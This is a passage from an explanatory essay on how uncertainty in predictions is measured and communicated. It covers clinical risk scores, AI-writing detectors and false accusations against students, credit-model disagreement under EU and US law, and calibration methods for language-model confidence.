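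Patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a "70% chance of survival". The member said that a range around that figure might have changed the treatment, and would have helped the family weigh its benefits against its side effects. The member also accepted that some patients wouldn't want the information, for example if only one treatment was available. People who join such groups may be more interested in the details than most patients, so their views aren't enough to decide what everyone should be told.

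Riley and colleagues therefore recommend that developers always calculate the uncertainty, but not that doctors always present it. This is sensible because a doctor can withhold a range that a patient doesn't want but can't provide one that nobody has calculated. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model could also give no prediction when the effective sample size is below ten. They still support using models whose estimates vary widely for individuals, because a model can improve decisions across a population even when an equally good model would lead to different advice for some patients.

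It may be most useful to tell the patient at 12% about a source of uncertainty that can be removed. When a cholesterol or blood pressure reading is missing, QRISK fills in an average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. In the practices that Li, Sperrin and colleagues studied, an average of 64% of patients had no cholesterol ratio on record. A doctor could explain that about 12 in 100 people with the same recorded information become ill within ten years, that a different model might give a figure below the treatment threshold, and that a blood test would replace one of the model's assumed values with a measurement.

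## AI-writing detectors: scores used against students

When a detector marks an essay as AI-written, the score goes to a teacher, who may report the student for misconduct. The student can't opt out the way a patient who distrusts a risk estimate can usually decline the treatment. Turnitin sells one of the most widely used detectors to universities, and its *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) states that only instructors and administrators can see the score. A student may therefore first hear of the score as part of an accusation.

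### What the percentage measures

Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the percentage as the share of qualifying text that probably came from a large language model. A score of 40% means the software attributes 40% of that text to AI, not that there is a 40% chance the student cheated. A score of 100% doesn't mean certainty.

Turnitin's AI score is the percentage of a document's long-form prose that the software flags as AI-written, according to the company's *AI writing detection in the classic report view*. If a 1,500-word student report contains 1,000 words of such prose and the software flags 400 of them, the score is 40%, although the flagged words make up 27% of the report.

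The 2023 version of the software calculated the percentage by dividing a paper into overlapping segments of about five to ten sentences and giving each sentence a score between 0 and 1. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) cites Turnitin's claim that its false-alarm rate, the share of human writing that it flags as AI, is below 4% for sentences and below 1% for whole documents. At a rate of 4%, a human-written essay of 50 sentences would have two flagged sentences on average. Low percentages are therefore particularly unreliable, and Turnitin's tests found more false alarms among them. For scores from 1% to 19%, teachers see an asterisk instead of a number and no highlighted text, according to UW-Superior's guide *Canvas*. Turnitin introduced the asterisk after feedback from teachers, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*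 (2023).

Other detectors use different scales. GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text was written by a human, by AI or by both, then reports the most probable label with a confidence level. A 90% probability from GPTZero and a 90% score from Turnitin are therefore hard to compare, as the old confidence scores for house valuations were.

### How many flagged students are innocent

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations if few students use AI. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 80% of those and flags 1% of the human ones. It flags 80 AI essays and 9 human ones, so about 10% of the flagged students are innocent. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector flags 16 of them and about 10 human ones, and 38% of the flagged students are innocent. In general,

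share of flags that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db],

where b is the share of essays written by AI, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 16 | 9.8 | 38% |
| 20 | 80% | 0.1% | 16 | 1.0 | 6% |
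| 100 | 4% | 1% | 4 | 9 | 69% |

The last row shows what could happen if everyone who used AI also disguised it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Two leading detectors then caught fewer than 4% of them. When AI users evade detection, a flag becomes weaker evidence against everyone else, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

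Nobody knows the true share of AI-written essays, but Turnitin's data give a rough idea. Mitchell (2026), in *US students lead AI writing use, Turnitin report finds*, reports that 19.4% of submissions from American higher education scored above 80%, compared with 9.8% in the UK. If at most 1% of human essays score that high, no more than about 5% of these American flags and 10% of the British ones are false. The proportion of false flags could be much higher in a class where few students use AI, and a teacher can't tell from the score whether theirs is such a class.

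Students also hand in many essays. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.1%, the chance is 4%. Both figures assume that errors are independent. If the errors depend on a student's usual style, fewer students get false flags, but those students get them repeatedly.

Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) describes a memo from Washington State University, which cancelled its detection contract in February. The university had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. Assuming a 1% false-positive rate, it estimated that almost 1,500 had been wrongly flagged. A third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence.

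### Error rates in recent tests

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on purely human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was available. GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of each year's essays as AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%.

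The "mixed" label was much less reliable. Counting it as AI use raised Pangram's false-alarm rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Because each person submitted several essays, a university that treated an "AI-written" or "mixed" label on any essay as proof of misconduct would have wrongly accused 12% of the 2022 applicants.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by professional writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. A detector that flags none of 495 passages could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, and student essays may be harder to classify.

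Free detectors can be far worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of University of Chicago research, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. The underlying paper of the same title (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, then choose a detector that stays below that limit. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. Even at that rate, 23% of flags would be false if AI wrote 20 of every 1,000 essays. The computer scientist Soheil Feizi has proposed a stricter limit of 0.01%, according to TRAILS, an AI research institute. That would reduce the share of false flags to less than 1%.

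There is less independent evidence on Turnitin. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reports that the company declined to let journalists test its detector. Luckhurst's *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (2026) describes a later test by Lucky Atamhenwan on 81 essays, in which Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays but did worse on those partly written by AI. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) adds that such tools may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use. A teacher who punishes a 60% score more severely than a 30% score is therefore relying on the percentage, which is the least accurate part of the result.

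A detector's score also doesn't show whether a student used AI to write an essay or only to polish it. Karr and colleagues took 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged, and had an AI model improve the prose. Pangram then flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The instructions allowed more rewriting than a grammar check would, so these rates may not apply to lighter editing. The ideas in the older abstracts were certainly human, but whether flagging the polished versions is a mistake depends on the university's rules about AI assistance.

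### Second-language and autistic writers

The best-known evidence of bias is from 2023. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to write more predictably. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

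Newer commercial detectors may not have this problem. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false alarms were more common among international applicants or those who had taken English tests. But these people were applying to a competitive American programme, and their English was probably better than many students'. Turnitin says it found a significant difference only for texts under 300 words, which its detector no longer scores.

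Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English writers before ChatGPT's release. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same texts. After professional editors improved the English, one detector's rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%, so writing more like a native speaker does not reliably prevent false alarms. The study had no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

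Autistic students have also reported false accusations. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared posts from autism forums on Reddit with posts from general forums. An AI-writing detector flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the general forum posts, a small but statistically significant difference. The detector dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about the ones universities use now.

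### Answering a score

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, got a zero for a history essay about Christianity. According to Roth (2025), in *Adelphi student sues university over allegations he used AI to write essay*, his professor told him that his voice wasn't coming through and that he must have used AI to polish the work. Newsday reports that the university considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Turnitin had given the essay a score of 100%, but the violation report didn't explain how the software reached that figure, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*.

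Newby said he wrote the essay himself, with help only from a tutor in the university's programme for autistic students. According to The College Fix, his family cited handwritten notes and hours of tutoring in which he refined his essays sentence by sentence. The tutoring could also explain the polished style that the professor and the university had treated as suspicious.

After a misconduct hearing, Adelphi found against Newby, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. He sued under a New York procedure for challenging such decisions, according to the law firm Steptoe. The university defended its process in court papers, according to the news site Particle.news. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled that the finding and the denial of the appeal were "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear his record, Newsday reports.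 American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn universities' academic integrity decisions, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026), so few students can count on the same result.

Students in England and Wales can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) discusses cases the ombudsman published in July 2025. In one, a student told a misconduct panel that they had used Google to find synonyms because English wasn't their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint, noting among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for students whose first language isn't English.

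In another case, the university didn't show an international student the evidence before the oral hearing or let them submit mitigating evidence in writing. The ombudsman upheld that complaint in full. An autistic student was cleared only when the university reconsidered its decision. The same software had flagged one of that student's earlier essays, which also turned out to be human-written, so some errors seem to depend on a writer's style.

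A student can answer a plagiarism accusation by comparing the essay with its alleged source, but an AI detector provides no source to compare. The best available evidence of how the student wrote the essay is usually drafts, notes, the document's edit history or an oral explanation of the argument. *Proving Humanity* (Authors Alliance, 2026) describes a 2023 case at the University of California, Davis, in which several detectors supported a professor's accusation, but the university dropped it after the student produced his document history. Such evidence isn't conclusive, because a student can retype AI text by hand. A student who kept no drafts has even less to offer, though that isn't a sign of guilt.

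Students may also try a second detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 news articles human-written when Pangram had labelled all 500 AI-written. Such a disagreement gives a student grounds to ask for a review, but doesn't show which detector is right. Agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may react to the same features of the student's style.

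John Milliken argues in a comment on Aformeziem's article that relying on detectors effectively makes students prove their innocence. The calculation above supports his objection. When 38% of flags are false, a flag justifies talking to the student but not punishing them.

### The case for using detectors

Turnitin agrees that a score shouldn't decide a case. Its guidance calls the score "a single data point" for teachers to weigh against what they know about the student. *In the AI arms race, teachers can use detection tools* (Nelson, 2026), by a Turnitin product director, argues that detectors give teachers the confidence to talk to students about AI. Universities also have to deal with prohibited AI use. In Isley and colleagues' data, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, although the programme prohibited it. Oral examinations and supervised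 writing would provide better evidence, but they take more staff time.

The strongest argument for detectors is that people are much worse at this task. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Their AUROC was 0.70. The results imply that the officers considered about 72% of the AI essays and a third of the human ones at least somewhat likely to be AI-written. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, they would suspect about 72 correctly and 300 wrongly, so about 80% of the suspected writers would be innocent. Even suspicion that falls short of an accusation can do harm, because the officers gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written. A university that turns off its detector still has to stop teachers from acting on their own suspicions.

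### How teachers and students read the scores

Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly, and a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. Chambers and Kelley also warn that people often interpret a detector's probability as its degree of certainty, which can be misleading.

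In a 2026 YouGov survey, 75% of students who used AI felt stressed about false accusations, and the figure for international students was 81%. Isabelle Bambury of Studiosity, a company that sells study support to universities, reports the survey in another comment on Aformeziem's article.

These surveys measure use, accusations and worry, but not whether teachers know that a score of 40% refers to a share of the text, or how often panels mistake a score of 100% for proof. They also can't show whether scores help teachers make fairer decisions. Researchers could test that by giving teachers essays of known origin, showing the scores to only half of the teachers, and counting how many honest students each group would report.

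## Credit decisions: what applicants are entitled to know about uncertainty

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. She is called CK in the resulting judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had carried out the assessment, told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing.

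From this, CK couldn't tell how close she had come to getting the contract, or whether another equally accurate model would have accepted her. A loan applicant can be in the same position. The gap between the applicant's score and the lender's cut-off shows how close the result was, and comparing it with what other reasonable models would have decided shows how arbitrary it was.

### When equally accurate models disagree

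Predictive multiplicity means that models with similar overall accuracy give different predictions for the same person. Such models can make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. Developers choose which records to use, how to prepare them and what kind of model to train, and these choices affect who gets refused credit. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues stress in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) that multiplicity isn't the developer's fault, because perfect accuracy is rarely possible.

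A lender can measure the disagreement by bootstrapping, which medical researchers use to put a range around a patient's risk. It retrains its model on, for example, 100 random samples of its past borrowers and counts how many of the 100 models would accept the applicant. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, turn the results into a measure called self-consistency, the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about the applicant:

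self-consistency = 1 − 2ra / (n(n − 1)),

where r is the number of models that refuse, a is the number that accept and n is the total.

| Models that refuse | Models that accept | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 86 | 14 | 0.76 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.58 |
| 52 | 48 | 0.50 |

If 52 models refuse an applicant and 48 accept, two models picked at random agree about half the time. The applicant gets no loan if the bank happens to use one of the 52.

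Two applicants can get the same split of approvals and refusals for different reasons. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. The 100 models put Clara's risk between 9% and 11%, and David's between 2% and 30%. Both could be refused by 52 of the models. Clara's estimates are all close to the limit, and the bank has to set a limit somewhere. David's vary more because the models have learned much less about people like him, so a record of his rent payments might move his estimates clearly to one side of the limit. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposes measuring this spread directly, as a "viable prediction range" across competing models.

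Agreement between models doesn't show that a refusal is right. If CK's file had listed someone else's debt, all 100 models might have refused her. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a medical study, notes that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, regardless of whether it is correct. Models can also all refuse an applicant who would probably repay. If they all estimate a 12% risk of default, they all refuse, but about 88 in 100 such applicants would repay if the estimate is calibrated.

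A lender could make its decisions more stable by taking a majority vote of the 100 models, but it would still refuse an applicant who lost the vote 52–48. Meyer, Kim and colleagues warn in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) that combining models this way can hide the disagreement between them and make decisions harder to challenge.

### Who gets arbitrary results

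Cooper and colleagues retrained models 101 times on several public datasets. In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one of about 0.5. In an older dataset on incomes, most people were above 0.9. How arbitrary the predictions are therefore depends heavily on the data and the kind of model.

The researchers also used American mortgage applications from 2017, including 244,107 from New York. These records contain lenders' decisions but not repayments, so they can't show which refused applicants would have repaid. Single models missed about 10% of positive cases. When the system gave no prediction for anyone with a self-consistency below 0.75, it missed 3.3% of the remaining positive cases among Hispanic or Latino applicants and 2.2% among others. But it also left many applicants without a prediction.

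Cooper and colleagues rarely found that one demographic group got more arbitrary predictions than another. But an earlier study, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), found that in data on violent reoffending, models within one percentage point of the best accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

The results may differ partly because the two studies measured different things. The 2019 study counted everyone about whom at least one competing model disagreed, whereas self-consistency reflects how many models disagree. A person refused by 99 models and accepted by one counts as a conflict in the first measure but has a self-consistency of 0.98. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that the degree of overlap between the models' predictions is what matters.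 Even when many good models exist, they may disagree much less than a worst-case analysis suggests.

Credit predictions could still be more uncertain for some groups of applicants. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that past discrimination and under-representation in lending can cause this by leaving some applicants with incomplete or noisy credit histories. Its example is a hypothetical credit model, and there seem to be no public figures on how often banks' actual models would disagree about an applicant.

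### The right to an explanation in Europe

When a fully automated decision significantly affects people, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the decision is based on a contract or their consent, they can also ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

An Austrian court decided in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't told CK enough about her score, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the company's answer sufficient. She challenged this in another court, whose expert recommended giving her the data behind the score, the formula and the value she received for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check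 the explanation.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people like CK have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so giving them only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

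A bank could follow that suggestion by telling an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her monthly income had been €200 higher. This would show her how close she was to approval under the bank's model, but not that 48 of 100 retrained models would have accepted her. The advice may also go out of date. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that a model update can invalidate steps an applicant has already taken to get a better decision.

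The ruling does not require a company to state the uncertainty of an individual score. A bank that has trained only one model has no 52–48 split between models to disclose, and a right to learn what the bank did is a weak basis for making it train 99 more. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore go further than the ruling when they say that European data protection law arguably entitles people to know about such disagreement.

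Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more, and Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal such secrets. The Court held that a country can't decide in advance that trade secrets outweigh an applicant's right of access. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

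The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds rights specifically for borrowers, under national rules due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation from a human, give their own view and request a review of the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing. An applicant could argue that these risks include being rejected when an equally good model would have accepted them, but the directive doesn't expressly require the lender to disclose that risk.

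### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also entitles mortgage applicants to copies of home valuations. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it. Applicants can get a free copy of the credit report used in the decision and dispute mistakes in it.

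A notice might give a score of 640 on a scale from 300 to 850. An applicant could mistake that range for the uncertainty of the score. The lender doesn't have to reveal its cut-off, so the applicant can't tell whether 640 was 5 or 60 points too low. The lender also doesn't have to state how much the score would vary between equally good models.

The duty to give reasons could still make multiplicity awkward for lenders. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that a bank may find it harder to justify a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. But applicants can't make this argument unless they know that such a model exists.

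### What the lender learns and what the applicant learns

The EU's AI Act requires companies to give more information about accuracy to lenders than to applicants. Providers, which develop AI systems, must document how accurate their high-risk systems are and give instructions for use to deployers, which use the systems. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

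The required documentation covers accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a provider must therefore consider how well its system performs for individuals. If equally good models give strongly conflicting predictions for someone, none of those predictions is reliable. The researchers recommend that providers measure this conflict and share the results with deployers, who could then judge whether an output is reliable enough to use.

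This reading is plausible but open to dispute. A provider writes its instructions before any particular person applies, so "specific persons" may mean only kinds of people, such as the self-employed. Even under the researchers' proposal, the bank would learn about a 52–48 split but wouldn't have to tell the applicant.

These duties also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. An applicant in 2029 could therefore still get a score from a system outside these rules.

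Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a decision based on the system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part.

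It isn't clear whether loan applicants can use Article 86 yet. The current text, published in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, and the exceptions don't mention Article 86. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that its system doesn't legally count as high-risk before then.

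| Rule | Who gets the information | What they get | Uncertainty of the individual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The applicant, on request | How the company used their data to reach the result | Not expressly required |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The applicant, on request | An explanation that covers logic and risks, and a review | Not expressly required |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The lender | Instructions that cover the system's accuracy | Required only on a disputed reading |
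| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly required |
| US refusal notices | The applicant | Main reasons, and the credit score if the lender relied on it | Not required |

### Should lenders have to disclose it?

Besides supporting a request for review, disclosure could help applicants decide when to supply more data. If the models' risk estimates varied widely, the applicant would know it was worth sending the bank more information. The applicant could also try another lender, but that may not help if both lenders buy their scores from the same company.

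Banks could use the same information to decide which applications a human should check. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment with income data, predictions were wrong for almost 40% of people with low self-consistency, compared with 8% of the rest. If lending data behaved similarly, a reviewer would find about five times as many mistakes by checking inconsistent cases as by checking the same number of other cases. But a reviewer who sees only the same file may do no better than the models, so applicants should be able to add evidence, such as recent payslips. The review also needs a deadline, because when the system declines to predict, the applicant has no loan until someone makes a decision.

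The computing time needed to measure disagreement shouldn't be a serious obstacle for models of this kind, since Cooper and colleagues trained several million in roughly ten hours. Trade secrets are also a weak objection, because a count of how many models refused or accepted an applicant reveals very little about a bank's formula.

Gaming is a greater concern when applicants learn which facts would have changed the result, because some may misreport those facts. A single 52–48 split doesn't show them what to change, but they could learn something by applying repeatedly with slightly different details and seeing how the split moved. A bank might therefore disclose the split only once per application period.

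No published experiment appears to have told loan applicants how uncertain a decision was. Meyer and colleagues came closest when they surveyed 358 American adults about eight other uses of AI, including tax audits and access to a health plan. Participants rated the fairness of a system, learned that an equally good model gave different results in some cases, and rated the system again. Their average ratings hardly changed, although participants were more likely to question the outcomes than the use of AI itself.

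Participants had much stronger views about what should happen when models disagree. They preferred to leave those cases to a human expert and strongly opposed using the original model. Their least favourite option was a random choice between equally good models, which some philosophers regard as the fairest solution.

In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which 368, 713 and 416 participants risked coins to apply to an AI for loans, using an invented business owner's profile. Each application cost 50 coins and each approved loan paid 100, so applying was worthwhile on average only if the chance of approval was above 50%. Participants could also pay to try to improve their credit score.

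People thought the AI was less fair when it was biased against their group, but they were just as willing to keep applying and to work on their credit score. Applicants' opinions of a decision may therefore be a poor predictor of what they do next. A disclosure could make them feel better informed without leading them to request a review. Gemalmaz and Yin also describe an earlier loan experiment by Yurrita and others, in which explanations and a chance to contest the decision affected perceived fairness but human oversight hardly did.

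Telling people how close they came may also hurt them. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) cites research in which rejected candidates saw how their test scores compared with those of successful candidates. They considered the process fairer but thought less of themselves.

A more serious danger is that applicants will misread agreement between models as proof that the refusal was right. Someone who learns that all 100 models produced a refusal may not bother to check their credit file for mistakes, even though a mistake could have caused all 100 refusals. A bank that discloses the split should therefore show the applicant the main data it used and explain how to correct any errors.

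Disclosure could also shift work from the bank to the applicant, who would have to understand the number, collect evidence and argue the case. People with time, confidence or a lawyer would benefit most. A bank could reduce this problem by reviewing every refusal on which its models disagree, without waiting for a complaint. It would have to keep those reviews quick and easy. Otherwise, *Unequal Uncertainty* warns, people with poor credit records could face burdensome checks more often than others.

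## Chatbot answers: how language models estimate their own confidence

A bank can count how many of its retrained models would refuse an applicant, because each model gives one of two answers. A chatbot replies in free text, and one reply can contain many claims. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a medical answer that is confident about general facts but uncertain about listeria. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A score of 60% for the whole answer would be calibrated, but the reader couldn't tell from it which claim to check.

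Differences in wording can also make a language model's confidence look too low. A model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities depend on the exact wording, so "Take it with food" and "Have the tablet during a meal" get separate probabilities even though they give the same advice. Suppose a model spreads 90% of its probability evenly over five wordings of the right advice. Each wording gets 18%, which looks like serious doubt, although the advice itself has a probability of at least 90%.

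### Ways to compute a confidence score

A score based on token probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them. Villavicencio and colleagues scored each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If a model splits "uncertainty" into three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the word's score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 71%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often withhold these probabilities from outsiders. The main weakness of token probabilities is that they measure how predictable a word is, not whether the claim is true. A low probability may only mean that another word would have worked as well.

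A user can also ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, which adds only a few tokens to the answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which stated percentages were more reliable than token probabilities for models trained on human feedback. But the percentage is generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect how the user phrased the request. Stated percentages can also be coarse. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to report its confidence gave only multiples of 10%.

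Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. With dates, a program can easily detect the disagreement. With free text, it must first work out which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers that imply each other and then measures how spread out the groups are:

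semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, however differently the model words them. An even split between two meanings gives 1, and three different birthdays in three attempts give 1.58.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them takes more. The method also misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. If nine of those answers had been "2", the semantic entropy would have been only 0.47.

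A probe is a small additional model that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these numbers contain information about accuracy. A probe takes little compute to run, but developers need access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers to train it. Its main weakness is that a probe trained on trivia may have learned signs of error that don't apply to medical questions.

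Developers can instead train the language model itself to state accurate percentages. He and colleagues compare their own method with one called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), whose reward for each answer is

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong answer loses 0.81 with 90% confidence but only 0.01 with 10%. Retraining a model is expensive, but afterwards each answer costs no more than asking for a percentage. The weakness is that developers can train only on questions with checkable answers, and the improvement may not carry over to other questions.

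### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides data for an example. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each one. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. Of the other 87, the model solved nine, and the program Lean checked the proofs.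 The model gave its percentages before it began work, whereas a chatbot's confidence in an answer is about finished work, but the calculation is the same. The table merges the paper's five bins into three.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Gap in percentage points | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 | 23.0 |
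| 60% to 69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 | 12.4 |
| 70% or more | 26 | 76.2% | 6 (23.1%) | 53.1 | 15.9 |

The last column adds up to 51.3 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.513. According to its own estimates, the model should have solved about 54 problems.

The estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try. The model solved four of the 17 problems for which its confidence was at least 75%, but only five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71. A developer could keep this ranking and correct the percentages with Platt scaling, one of the standard methods the survey lists. Platt scaling uses the same formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to exaggerate an AI's confidence, but with α and β chosen to match the observed success rates.

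ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers 90% confidence and another 50 answers 50% confidence, and 35 in each group are right. With all the answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, it is 0.2. ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, so the model from the first section that attached 70% to every answer would have an ECE of 0.

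### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

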